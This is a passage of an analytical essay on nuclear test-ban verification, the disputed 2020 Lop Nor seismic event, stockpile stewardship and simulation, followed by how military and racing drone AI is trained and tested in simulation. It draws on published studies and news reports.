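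The treaty already contained a remedy, which required each side, on ratification, to give the other the yields of two past explosions at each of its test areas so that the other could adjust its formula. But the Senate would not ratify while senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests, so the figures did not arrive until June 1988. In 1986 the NRDC, a private group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences began setting up seismic stations near the two countries' test sites. Arms Control Wonk's *Joint Verification Experiments* credits this initiative with prompting the two governments to run their own experiment.

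In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The Reagan administration wanted to show the value of a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the shock wave crushes the cable from the end nearest the explosion. They use the rate at which the cable shortens to calculate the speed of the shock wave, and use that speed to estimate the yield.

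CORRTEX measured the August explosion in Nevada at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty's limit. Distant Soviet seismic stations measured it at 140, which the Soviet news agency TASS reported as the planned yield. The State Department declared that the test had complied with the treaty, and it almost certainly had. An error of one metre in the distance between the bomb and the CORRTEX cable can shift the result by about 50 kilotons. But the United States had been accusing the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty on evidence that was no better.

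CORRTEX also needs a hole beside the bomb before the explosion, so it cannot detect a secret test. According to van der Vink and Paine, a former Pentagon official wrote that some of his colleagues saw this as an advantage, because working on CORRTEX took time away from pursuing a complete ban. The Senate approved the threshold treaty and its new protocol in 1990 by 98 to 0.

### Two tremors near Lop Nor

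Everyone in the threshold dispute agreed that explosions had taken place, but the dispute over a 1979 satellite signal was about whether there had been one at all. On 22 September an American Vela satellite recorded a double flash from somewhere over the South Atlantic or the southern Indian Ocean. A White House panel of scientists concluded that it was probably not a nuclear explosion and suggested that a small meteoroid hitting the satellite could have caused the signal. Other government scientists and intelligence analysts believed it was a test, most likely an Israeli one. Search aircraft found no fresh debris, no state has admitted to a test, and the question is still open.

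A more recent case concerns Lop Nor (also spelled Lop Nur), China's nuclear test site in the western desert. On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that DiNanno also said China had used decoupling to conceal its testing and was preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. This was the first time the United States had directly accused China of breaking its obligations as a signatory of the 1996 treaty.

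The CTBTO (2026) replied the same day that its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at that time, and that later, more detailed analysis had not changed the finding. On 11 February a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the accusation groundless and said that the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests, which President Trump had threatened to do in October 2025.

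Another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, said on 17 February that the event had taken place at 09:18 Greenwich Mean Time with a magnitude of 2.75, and that a seismic station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres away, had recorded it. *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) quotes him as seeing "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. The documented Chinese tests of 1990 to 1996 had magnitudes between 4.9 and 6.5, according to *A Nuclear Test in China, Maybe* (Dengler, 2026).

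That day the CTBTO (2026) issued a second statement, saying that its network had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at the time in question. Both were far too small for the CTBTO to determine their cause with confidence. This is compatible with the first statement, which said that nothing had looked like a nuclear explosion, although Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds the change between the statements hard to explain. The network can reliably recognise explosions above about 500 tons, and it sometimes records much weaker events.

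NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors for nuclear tests, published its own analysis on 19 February. It found a small signal from the Lop Nor region at the alleged time. According to Osugi, it estimated that an explosion producing this signal would have had a yield of 3 to 15 tons. The P waves were strong compared with the shear waves, as expected from an explosion. But a natural earthquake can look the same when only one good station has recorded it, and the location was uncertain. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

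Other evidence has not settled the matter. Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of the site's northern tunnel area from March 2020 with others taken three days after the alleged test, and saw no significant change. But Lop Nor is large, and a test might have taken place elsewhere on the site or left no mark on the surface. Nobody has announced detecting radioactive gas. Yeaw would not say whether the United States had intelligence beyond the seismic record, so the government may know more than it has published.

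*China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a paper from the German research institute SWP, takes the American claim more seriously than most and suggests that the second tremor was the cavity collapsing after the explosion. An explosion and the collapse of its cavity should happen in the same place, but the CTBTO's coordinates for the two events are nearly 60 kilometres apart. Osugi also puts both of them more than 100 kilometres from the test site. These locations don't support the paper's explanation, but they don't rule it out, because coordinates based on so few data could be badly wrong.

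### From five tons to a kiloton

The magnitude–yield relation shows how little the figure of 2.75 settles. With the Semipalatinsk constants,

Y = 10^((2.75 − 4.45)/0.75) ≈ 0.0054 kilotons

or about 5 tons. The Nevada constants give about 36 tons. Lop Nor is closer to Semipalatinsk and probably resembles it more, and 5 tons falls within NORSAR's range. Even so, seismologists fitted these constants mainly to explosions of a kiloton or more, and nobody can be sure that they hold for one several hundred times smaller.

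All of these figures assume that rock closely surrounded the bomb. If it exploded in a cavity, the cavity weakened the signal, and the real yield was larger by the same factor. Liang cites the National Academies' 2012 figures, which put the largest recorded reduction at a factor of 70, in salt, and say the reduction in harder rock would be a factor of 20 to 40. The table multiplies each starting estimate by these factors.

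| Starting estimate | No cavity (tons) | Factor of 20 | Factor of 40 | Factor of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORSAR, lowest | 3 | 60 | 120 | 210 |
| Semipalatinsk constants | 5.4 | 110 | 220 | 380 |
| US government, from SWP | 10 | 200 | 400 | 700 |
| NORSAR, highest | 15 | 300 | 600 | 1,050 |
| Nevada constants | 36 | 720 | 1,440 | 2,520 |

Even without the Nevada row, one weak recording could have come from an explosion of anywhere from 3 tons to about a kiloton. Most of that range comes from the assumption about the cavity. Ben Dando, who leads NORSAR's verification work, gave Brumfiel similar estimates of perhaps tens of tons without decoupling, and hundreds of tons or even a kiloton with it.

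The geology is also disputed. Rodgers and Bermudez write that Lop Nor lies in a salt lake and is therefore well suited to decoupling, which would favour the right-hand column. Liang notes that China's earlier tests there took place in granite or other rock, which would favour the middle columns. The National Academies also warned that a tester could not be sure in advance how much a cavity would weaken the signal. A violator therefore faces uncertainty too, because a cavity that works less well than planned could expose the test.

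SWP's argument about yield assumes that the explosion was decoupled, which the seismic record does not show. On that assumption, SWP multiplies 10 tons by 20 to 40 to get 200 to 400 tons, and reasons that so large a yield strongly suggests a nuclear explosion because the permitted experiments with chemical explosives are smaller. Without a cavity, the same record fits a few tons of conventional explosive or a minor earthquake. The public evidence is consistent with a nuclear test but falls well short of establishing one.

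Kitov (2026) writes in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* that the network's routine threshold is too high to catch weapon-sized explosions if a cavity muffles them. His remedy is to search the day's recordings for signals that match known events, a technique he and his colleagues also used in North Korea. Liang cites two specialists at the Livermore weapons laboratory who estimate that such comparisons might lower the threshold at known test sites to a few tons or less.

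### A tunnel in Nevada and an exercise in Namibia

On 30 September 2026, the agency that runs America's nuclear weapons laboratories set off chemical explosives in a tunnel at the Nevada test site. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026) reports that the aim was to improve the detection of decoupled, or muffled, explosions, and that the experiment also used radioactive tracers. Researchers will use the data to check their models and refine their detection software. The data may well help American analysts, but will do less to persuade other governments unless they can see it. It also cannot make up for the lack of a second good recording of the 2020 event.

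The 1996 treaty relies on inspectors in disputed cases, and in November 2026 the CTBTO rehearsed an inspection in Namibia. Robert Floyd, the organisation's head, described the exercise in a Kommersant interview, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* ("It worries me when states allow for a return to nuclear testing", 2026). About 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part, including Russians. One team had planted evidence of an imaginary test, without using nuclear material. Others played the inspectors, the inspected state and the governments that had requested the inspection. Floyd explained that the exercise was held because nobody can foresee every difficulty on paper.

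Even with the treaty in force, Lop Nor would have been hard to inspect. An inspection needs the votes of at least 30 of the 51 states on the organisation's executive council, so the decision to inspect would be political. The treaty also limits an inspection area to 50 kilometres across, and the CTBTO's two locations, taken at face value, are too far apart to fit into one area. Inspectors would also have had to arrive within weeks or months to find short-lived radioactive gas, but the public accusation came more than five years after the event.

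A refusal can also be informative. In the test ban talks of the late 1970s, American negotiators dropped their demand for compulsory inspections and agreed that a state could refuse a request if it gave its reasons. They reasoned that no government would let inspectors visit the site of a real secret test, whatever the treaty required. A government with nothing to hide would have a strong motive to agree, so others could treat a poorly explained refusal as evidence. Critics replied that a state might also agree to a visit because it was confident that inspectors would find nothing.

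### What counts as adequate

No monitoring system can exclude every possible violation, so somebody has to decide how much doubt is acceptable. In her history of nuclear verification, the political scientist Nancy Gallagher argued that technical evidence does not settle this question. In Daley's summary, the evidence narrows the range of reasonable opinion, because detectors have known limits and evasion has drawbacks. Political actors choose a standard within that range, and some choose it to get the result they want. An opponent of a treaty can assume that every step of an evasion goes well and treat any remaining chance of evasion as disqualifying, while a supporter can stress how hard the evasion would be and what a state would lose if caught.

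The threshold treaty is good evidence for her view. The Nixon and Ford administrations knew that their yield estimates could be wrong by a factor of two and judged them adequate. They reasoned that they would notice a sustained series of tests above the limit, and an occasional one would bring little military benefit. In the 1980s the Reagan administration cited the same factor of two as a reason to renegotiate. It had also said openly that it wanted to keep testing, so better measurements would not have removed its main objection to a complete ban.

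The same thing happened in the debate over that ban. In the National Academies' account, some opponents held that the Soviet Union could hide explosions of up to 100 kilotons in large cavities. Supporters answered that such a cavity would be an unprecedented feat of engineering, and put the practical limit at around one kiloton. Both sides accepted the physics of decoupling, but their estimates differed by a factor of 100 because they made different guesses about what a determined government would attempt.

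Gallagher's argument has limits, because better instruments leave less room for such guesses. In 1958 the experts hoped to identify explosions of one to five kilotons with a network that had not been built. In 2026 governments were arguing about a signal equivalent to between 3 and 15 tons of TNT. No American official could now plausibly claim that China had exploded a 20-kiloton device packed tightly in rock undetected.

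Paul Nitze, a veteran negotiator who advised President Reagan, proposed a practical standard in 1988, when the Senate was considering a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. He said verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the violator its benefit. This standard depends on how much a violator could gain before the other side found out and how long a response would take, so it doesn't require detecting every violation. The physicist Panofsky applied a standard of adequate or effective verification to the threshold treaty's new protocols in *Verification of the Threshold Test Ban* and concluded that they met it.

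Nitze's test makes the judgement more orderly, but it is still political because people can disagree about which violations are militarily significant. A single 5-ton explosion would probably not qualify, but a series of tests at several hundred tons might, particularly for China, which has carried out only 45 known tests compared with more than a thousand by the United States. Seismology can help to estimate the size of such explosions, but their military value depends on what weapon designers could learn from them.

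## Why nuclear weapon designers needed to test

A test ban limits weapon development only if designers need test explosions, and for the simplest nuclear weapons they don't. Supporters value a ban largely for this limit. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), a joint statement by campaign groups, holds that a verifiable ban directly constrains every party's ability to develop new or more advanced nuclear weapons.

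### Bombs that nobody tested

On 6 August 1945 the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without ever having exploded one like it. Its designers had tested the parts separately and trusted the simple principle behind it, and they had barely enough enriched uranium for one bomb. They were far less sure of their plutonium bomb, which had a more demanding design, so they exploded one in the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July, before American forces dropped another on Nagasaki.

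South Africa built six uranium bombs, most of them in the 1980s, without a confirmed nuclear test. It had dug test shafts in the Kalahari desert, but in 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed the site and foreign governments pressed South Africa not to use it. South Africa cancelled the test but kept developing the bomb. Some analysts suspect that South Africa was involved in the unexplained double flash of 1979, though nobody has proved it. President de Klerk revealed the programme in 1993, after the country had dismantled the weapons.

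These cases fit the US National Research Council's 2012 finding that a country with modest industry and no test experience could confidently build and deploy a simple fission weapon without testing, if it had enough plutonium or enriched uranium. Getting that material is at least as great an obstacle as a test ban. A country could also field a more advanced weapon without testing it if another country provided a proven design. A test ban therefore does little to stop a country from acquiring its first simple fission weapon.

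### What designers learned from explosions

The Hiroshima bomb weighed more than four tonnes and released about 15 kilotons. A modern missile warhead weighs a few hundred kilograms and can release twenty or thirty times as much energy. Designers achieved this mainly through boosting, which adds a little fusion fuel to a fission weapon to make it more efficient, and two-stage thermonuclear weapons, which use one nuclear explosion to set off a second, larger one. Both leave less room for error, because if the first part of the process is weaker than planned, the rest may fail.

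No laboratory at the time could reproduce the temperatures and pressures inside a nuclear explosion, so designers had to test their calculations by exploding a device. Sometimes they were badly wrong. In 1954 the American thermonuclear test Castle Bravo released 15 megatons, about two and a half times what its designers expected, because they had misjudged how part of the fusion fuel would behave.

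Even a successful test gave designers limited information. Miller (2025) explains in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* that very little information about the inside of a nuclear weapon reaches the instruments. Designers could infer the yield and a few other broad features, but they had to use calculations to work out why the weapon had behaved as it did. Starting in the 1960s, physicists at the Livermore laboratory found that their computer models of past tests appeared to violate the conservation of energy. Solving this puzzle took about five decades and drew on better theory, better simulations and new experiments.

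Miller, a former director of Livermore, also rejects the common idea that tests certified weapons as reliable. There were too few tests to give meaningful statistics, and the tested device often differed considerably from the weapon in service. Experts certified a warhead by weighing test results together with calculations, non-nuclear experiments and the design's margin for error. Nuclear tests mattered most when a designer wanted to try a new concept or depart far from a proven one. As designers learned more, new concepts that resembled earlier designs needed fewer tests.

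### What each size of test is worth

The National Research Council listed what a state could plausibly achieve with underground tests of different yields. The gains are cumulative, and a state with long experience can also achieve everything a beginner can.

| Yield | Chance of hiding it | State with little test experience | State with long test experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear yield | Not prohibited | Simple, bulky fission weapons | Limited insights into boosted weapons |
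| Under 1 ton | Likely to stay hidden | Practice in weapons physics | Safety tests, some checks on designs and computer codes |
| 1–100 tons | Depends strongly on location | Safety tests, work on unboosted weapons | Some weapons with yields well below a kiloton |
| 100 tons–1 kiloton | Poor, but better with evasion | Improved fission designs | Full tests of compact weapons of up to 1 kiloton |
| 1–10 kilotons | Unlikely | First work on boosted weapons | Low-yield boosted weapons and some low-yield thermonuclear ones |
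| Above 10 kilotons | None | Eventually, boosted and thermonuclear weapons | New boosted and thermonuclear weapons, advanced strategic concepts |

The council warned that any such table oversimplifies, but in general designers learn most from the tests that are easiest to detect. The council judged that Russia and China could probably not deploy new types of strategic weapon outside their test experience without several explosions of more than a kiloton each. Other states would need explosions of that size before they could trust a modern two-stage weapon. This is fortunate by Nitze's standard, which asks whether a violation could bring a military benefit before others notice it, because a monitoring network can miss many small explosions and still detect those that matter most.

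Hydronuclear tests are the smallest nuclear tests. The chain reaction barely sustains itself and releases very little energy, and no known remote instrument can detect a properly contained test. The United States carried out 46 during the testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961, to find out whether an accidental detonation of a warhead's conventional explosive could start a nuclear explosion. President Eisenhower ruled that they did not count as weapon tests. The Soviet Union carried out about 90 up to 1990 and seems to have learned more from them about weapons physics. The council thought they might still help Russia maintain or modernise its arsenal, but found no significant advantage that a state could gain from tests with yields below one ton.

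The range from 100 tons to a kiloton is more worrying because tests of that size are useful and a state has some chance of hiding them. The tests that the United States accuses China of preparing would fall in this range. But states have usually needed several tests to gain enough confidence in a new weapon, and each test adds to the risk of exposure. The council calculated that a state with a 90 per cent chance of hiding one explosion has an 81 per cent chance of hiding two and a 73 per cent chance of hiding three. For ten, the chance falls to about 35 per cent.

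### Underground testing after 1963

The Limited Test Ban moved testing underground without reducing it. Prager and Córdova Carrizales (2026), in *Does nuclear stockpile stewardship's science diminish global security?*, put the totals at 1,030 American and 715 Soviet tests, using the Arms Control Association's tally. By the end of 1963 the United States had carried out 347 tests and the Soviet Union 221. They carried out another 683 and 494 after that, or about two-thirds of each country's total. The American average rose from about 18 tests a year to nearly 24. (The official American total of 1,054 includes 24 tests held jointly with Britain.)

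The treaty sharply reduced radioactive fallout, which was one of the public's main complaints about testing, but it barely restrained designers. Miller dates the introduction of America's "modern" weapon systems to the late 1960s, by which time every American test was underground. The 150-kiloton limit agreed in 1974 prevented full-yield tests of the largest warheads, but it allowed explosions in every yield range in the council's table.

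### How the United States replaced explosions

The last American test took place in Nevada in September 1992. Congress then imposed a temporary moratorium, which later presidents extended as a matter of policy. In 1993 President Clinton ordered a programme, which became known as science-based stockpile stewardship, to maintain the arsenal without explosions. Discover's *Testing Nuclear Weapons is More Important Than Ever* describes how Victor Reis, the official in charge, gathered the weapons laboratories' directors and leading scientists to plan it. Many older scientists doubted that computer models could replace tests.

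One part of the programme is subcritical experiments, in which scientists use conventional explosives to compress a small amount of nuclear material and measure how it behaves, without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The 1996 treaty allows this because there is no nuclear yield. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025), the United States had conducted 34 such experiments by August 2025 and planned to reach three a year by 2030. Two machines under construction in a Nevada tunnel complex will measure the material in more detail. One will X-ray it as it implodes, and the other will fire pulses of neutrons at it to measure how it reacts. Elsewhere, scientists study how plutonium and explosives age, and a large laser at Livermore fuses hydrogen in tiny capsules to produce conditions otherwise found only in stars and nuclear explosions.

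The computer codes combine these results. Each code simulates an explosion in small time steps, using equations for how each material moves, heats up and reacts. To check a code, analysts run it on the design of a weapon tested decades ago and compare its output with the yield and other data recorded at the time. In the testing era, they often had to adjust a code separately for each test, even within one family of designs. A code adjusted this way can reproduce an old explosion but may still predict a new one poorly. Miller reports that today's codes can match broad categories of warhead at once, often with few such adjustments, partly because supercomputers are about ten million times more powerful than they were thirty years ago. No single method can yet reproduce all the past tests.

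Every year, the directors of the three weapons laboratories and the commander of America's nuclear forces assess whether the weapons still work and whether a test is necessary. They have not yet asked for one. NTI's *How the U.S. Maintains Its Nuclear Arsenal* argues that the country understands its weapons better now than it did when it was exploding them. Prager and Córdova Carrizales, who criticise the programme, largely agree, and this improved understanding is why the programme worries them.

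### Do nuclear weapons now share AI's problem?

Prager and Córdova Carrizales call stewardship a "test-ban work-around". The 1996 treaty was supposed to slow weapon development by limiting what designers could learn. If laboratories can learn as much from lasers and supercomputers as from explosive tests, a state can comply with the ban and still improve its weapons without foreign seismometers recording anything. Russia, China, France and Britain have similar programmes. Prager and Córdova Carrizales would prefer the United States to have neither explosive tests nor a full stewardship programme. But other governments would find limits on stewardship much harder to check than a test ban, because a research programme of any size produces no seismic signal.

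Britain's next warhead, the A21, will be the first it has developed since it stopped testing underground, according to The War Zone's *How The U.K. Will Test Its New Nuclear Warhead*. The British government says its long technical experience and its investment in simulation, supercomputing and laboratory physics make this possible. The United States is also using artificial intelligence to design nuclear weapons, The Washington Times (2025) reported. Nuclear weapons now share part of military AI's problem, because some of their development has moved to computers that outsiders cannot observe.

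Alves Lozano (2025), in *From Ground Zero to Zeroes and Ones*, considers this secrecy an advantage because a real explosion helps rivals estimate a weapon's power and prepare for it. But the secrecy hurts arms control, since a government that cannot see what its rival is developing may assume the worst.

Weapon codes still depend on data from past explosions. The American ones draw on records of more than a thousand tests, and the AI model that the Washington Times described also relies on past test data. Zimmerman and Dorn, in *Computer Simulation and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, expected that designers could use the records to create new weapons without testing if the concepts were similar to proven ones. Miller sets much the same limit. France prepared for this limit by using its final tests, in 1995, to validate a deliberately robust design for later warheads.

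The ban therefore affects states very unequally. An experienced nuclear power can maintain its arsenal and modify it within limits, while a newcomer can run similar simulations on a fast computer but has few or no explosions of its own to check the results against. The United States has seen this as a benefit because it preserves the American lead. India saw it as a reason not to sign, and told negotiators in 1996 that it would accept no restraint while others kept their weapons.

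How much the ban still restrains the experienced powers depends on how far a new design can depart from tested ones before the codes become unreliable. Public evidence cannot settle this, because the designs and most of the test data are secret. The best public guide is the council's 2012 judgement that new strategic types would need several large explosions, but it is fourteen years old. Computers have improved a great deal since then, but the stock of American explosion data has not grown since 1992, so I expect better computing to extend the range of trustworthy designs without removing the limit.

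### The American argument over simulation

In October 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth defended the order as a way to make sure the weapons work (Losey 2025, *Experts*). Two days after Hegseth spoke, Energy Secretary Chris Wright, whose department runs the weapons laboratories, said the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosions and would check a weapon's other parts. In May 2026 Wright said there was no need for explosive testing but acknowledged that the president could still choose it (Salem 2026, *Wright*).

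The technical case for explosive tests comes mainly from Mark Schneider, an analyst whose September 2025 paper prompted Miller's reply. Schneider compares stewardship to putting aircraft into service without flying them. He also argues that the laboratories have a vested interest in an expensive programme and that a few tests would be cheaper. Miller answers that nuclear weapons never went through the equivalent of flight tests, even when testing was legal, and that the evaluated risks from ageing have so far been minimal. His account of how certification worked is persuasive. But he once ran one of these laboratories, and most of the programme's successes are classified, so outsiders have to take part of his case on trust.

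Some critics want more experiments, but not necessarily explosions. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), the think tank that published Schneider's paper, considers warhead developers "overly dependent on computer simulation". It recommends building prototypes and giving inexperienced designers more experimental work.

The disagreement may grow as the laboratories take on newer designs. Miller compares the weapons refurbished so far to a restored 1980s Chevrolet, but says the programme is beginning to consider designs that differ in some details from tested ones. Williams (2026), who heads the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the laboratories, told Congress in *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams* that the agency would no longer be solely a stewardship organisation. It intends to demonstrate novel weapon systems within two years and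 deliver them to the military within another two. If any of them differs too much from the tested designs, its developers will have to accept more doubt, change the design or ask for a nuclear test.

The United States would need 24 to 36 months to prepare a test under current policy, and its rivals would probably follow with their own. One nonproliferation analyst cited by the Congressional Research Service argues that a restart would let Russia and China catch up with the United States, which has done far more tests and has much better computers. This is especially plausible for China, because each new explosion would add proportionately far more to its short test record than to America's.

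## How military AI is trained and tested in simulation

Nuclear weapon designers can trust a simulation only for designs close to ones that have already been exploded. Developers of military AI have an easier problem, because they can often correct a faulty drone simulation with a few minutes of real flight. The best public evidence for this comes from drone racing, because racing teams publish their methods in detail and weapon makers rarely do. A racing drone carries no weapon and flies round a known course, so it is an easier case than a combat drone, but the development process is much the same.

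### From simulator to first flight

| Step | What the developers do | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Build the simulator | Write equations for how the vehicle moves and what its sensors record | Indoors |
| Train by trial and error | Let a control program fly, score it and adjust it | Indoors |
| Vary the conditions | Change the simulated drag, motors, lighting and so on | Indoors |
| Test against other agents | Pit the program against copies of itself or rival programs | Indoors |
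| Connect the hardware | Run the software on the vehicle's own computer, with simulated sensor data | Indoors, on a bench |
| Fly | Try the complete vehicle | Indoors for small drones, outdoors for most others |

A simulator calculates motion in short steps. In each step it takes the vehicle's position, speed and motor settings, calculates the forces and moves the vehicle slightly. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a racing drone from Delft University of Technology whose simulator used steps of a hundredth of a second. Some of the numbers in a simulator have to come from the real machine. To measure how the drone's unevenly distributed weight affected its spin, the Delft team took off the propellers, threw it spinning through the air and read the gyroscope.

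Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, starts with a control program that issues more or less random commands. The program is usually a small neural network, a model that turns an estimate of the vehicle's position and speed into steering or motor commands. After every step, the simulator awards points according to a rule the developers wrote, and an algorithm adjusts the network so that commands that led to more points become more likely. The program can therefore learn to fly without being shown how. But the developers have to write the scoring rule carefully, because the program learns to do whatever scores best, even if they didn't intend it.

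A program trained in one exact simulation may rely on details of the simulation that are inaccurate. Developers therefore vary the simulated conditions, a technique called domain randomisation. For its more cautious controllers, the Delft team randomly changed most of the drone's physical properties, such as drag and motor response, by up to 50 per cent. A program that can fly all these simulated drones can probably fly the real one too. More cautious controllers fly more slowly, however. The team's faster controllers were generally less reliable, and the fastest had trained with narrower variations in several properties.

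Before a flight, developers test the complete software with simulated cameras and motion sensors, then run it on the vehicle's own computer. These tests can expose timing problems. The Delft team simulated a 17-millisecond delay before each camera image reached the navigation software. At its top speed of 28 metres per second, the drone travels nearly half a metre in that time. Correcting for the delay cut the typical error in the drone's estimated path from 29 centimetres to 10.

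A small drone can make its first flight indoors, but a jet or a long-range munition needs open air. Developers then use the flight data to improve the simulator, so they usually repeat the sequence several times.

Different companies can do different parts of this work. The US Air Force is buying its first drone wingmen, uncrewed jets that will accompany crewed fighters, from Anduril and General Atomics. Six other companies are competing to supply the autonomy software, according to Novelly (2026), in *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*. A software company can complete most of the steps in the table without owning an aircraft.

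### Fifty minutes on one workstation

Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich and Intel, was the first autonomous drone to beat champion pilots in head-to-head races. Newer drones have surpassed it, but *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) gives enough detail to trace Swift's development in numbers.

Swift's control network took in 31 numbers, which described the drone's own motion, the position of the next gate's corners and the previous command. Two layers of 128 artificial neurons each turned these into four output numbers, one for total thrust and three for how fast the drone should rotate. A network of that shape has about 21,000 adjustable values, whereas a large language model has billions.

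The score at each step was, in simplified form,

score = λ(d₀ − d₁) + view + smoothness − crash

where d₀ and d₁ are the distances to the next gate before and after the step, and λ is a weight. The first term rewards progress. "View" gave points for keeping the next gate in front of the camera, "smoothness" discouraged abrupt commands, and "crash" took away five points if the drone hit a gate or the ground or left the course.

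The simulator flew 100 copies of the drone in parallel. Each attempt lasted up to 1,500 steps, and the copies took 100 million steps in total. That makes about 67,000 attempts, or more if many ended early in a crash. The run took 50 minutes on one workstation with a gaming graphics card.

The researchers then flew the real drone through the track in three full runs, totaling about 50 seconds, while a motion-capture system measured its position. They compared these measurements with the simulator's predictions and with the drone's own estimates. They then added the differences to the simulator and trained the controller for another 20 million steps, which would take ten minutes at the earlier pace.

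Swift needed more real flying than the figure of 50 seconds suggests. The researchers had already fitted the simulator's aerodynamics to measured flights on the same track, and its battery model to logs from real drones. They also recorded 483 laps by Swift, including practice, during a week at the track. Even so, a week of flying in one hall is very little physical testing for a machine that performs at the level of a world champion.

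The human pilots had a week to practise on the same track. Swift won 15 of its 25 races against three champions and set the fastest time by half a second. It lost four races by colliding with the opponent, four by hitting a gate and two by being slower.

### People against machines in 2025 and 2026

Swift raced on a track where its developers could measure everything. At an international competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, the organisers chose the hall, banned outside help with positioning and supplied the drones, each with a single forward-looking camera and motion sensors. The Delft team's drone won the tournament between people and machines, beating three world champions in knockout races. DeGeurin (2026), in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, calls this the first victory by an AI-controlled drone over a human pilot in an international racing competition.

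The official results make the victory look slightly less decisive. They give no finishing time for any of the three champions in the races they lost, which suggests that the champions crashed, and none for either drone in the final. But the Delft drone was clearly faster. It completed the course in under 17 seconds, more than three seconds faster than the best times two of the champions recorded in the tournament.

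Its controller had trained entirely in simulation and flew the real drone without retraining on flight data. This let the team train new controllers during the competition and choose between faster and safer ones.

*Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) reports that the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim won the next championship in January 2026, beating an autonomous drone by five races to four. In the deciding race, the drone clipped a gate and could not recover. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the losing team, said that unfamiliar lighting could interfere with the drone's camera and a nearby drone could disturb its sensors. The team had trained with simulated disturbances, but Al Shehhi said that in a real race "you only discover the problems after the flight".

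A larger contest in 2026, the AI Grand Prix, used simulation to select the teams that would fly real drones. Anduril, an American weapons company, founded it partly to find recruits. Troha (2026) reports in *Woodruff School Team Ranks Among Top 10 of AI Drone Competition* that about 3,000 teams took part in the virtual rounds. Only 15 went on to fly real drones in California in September, according to Brejlová's article about a Czech team, *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších* ("From thousands of teams to the top ten"). Each team received four identical drones and had to drop out if it wrecked them all. One drone hit the frame of the first gate at full speed and broke apart. The Czech team flew slowly, looking for one gate at a time, but still lost two of its drones and finished ninth.

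These teams had all done well in simulation, so the broken drones are a useful warning about relying on it. The real course was also fairly easy. On their website, AI Grand Prix, the organisers promised an indoor course with consistent lighting, which no battlefield has.

### Dogfights in a simulated F-16

The best-known military example dates from August 2020, when DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which AI agents flew simulated F-16 fighters in close combat. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) reports that eight teams spent less than a year developing their agents. Heron Systems, a small company, beat the other seven teams, and its agent then defeated an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0.

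*AI Versus Ace*, a news summary from the time, says that Heron's agent had flown 4 billion dogfights, equivalent to about 12 years of combat experience. These figures cannot both be right, because 12 years contain about 380 million seconds and the agent would have had to finish more than ten dogfights every second. The 4 billion probably refers to simulation steps of a tenth of a second each, which add up to 12.7 years. That would still be enough time for more than a million five-minute fights, far more than any human pilot could fly.

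The 5–0 score is weaker evidence of how the agents would perform in real air combat. The human pilot sat in a virtual-reality simulator, the aircraft could use only their guns, and the agents received exact information about where their opponent was. A real radar or camera gives less exact information, and an enemy can jam it. DARPA's programme manager spoke of success in a "limited environment", and the agency's next step was to try the algorithms on actual aircraft.

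### Where simulation falls short

The simulation-to-reality gap is the loss of performance when a system trained in simulation operates in the physical world. Kaufmann and colleagues found two main causes for their drone. It does not move exactly like the simulated one, and its real sensors give noisier estimates of its position. To measure the effect, they ran three other control methods, all designed for an idealised simulator, in a more realistic one. None completed a lap when the simulator included either realistic aerodynamics or noisy position estimates.

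One of those three methods used domain randomisation, which later worked very well for the Delft team. The technique's success seems to depend on how developers choose the variations and how good the simulator is. The Delft team also used some real flights. It added aerodynamic terms to its simulator after recording data from high-speed flights, and after a crash or repair it flew a lap with a safe controller to recalibrate the camera.

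For flight control, the gap between simulation and reality is now small. The Delft team's average lap times in simulation closely matched the real ones. Its simulated crash rates matched less well, because the simulator did not reproduce errors in the drone's camera-based position estimates. Some crashes also had causes that nobody had simulated. Hard turns pushed the motion sensor beyond its limit of 16 times the force of gravity. A camera cable bent under the load and touched other components, which corrupted three-quarters of the images on one flight. The team discovered both problems by flying and worked around them during the competition.

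Good measuring equipment still improves performance. *On Your Own* (2025) describes a racing drone that outperformed professional pilots in an arena with instruments to track it, but was only competitive with a champion in an arena without them.

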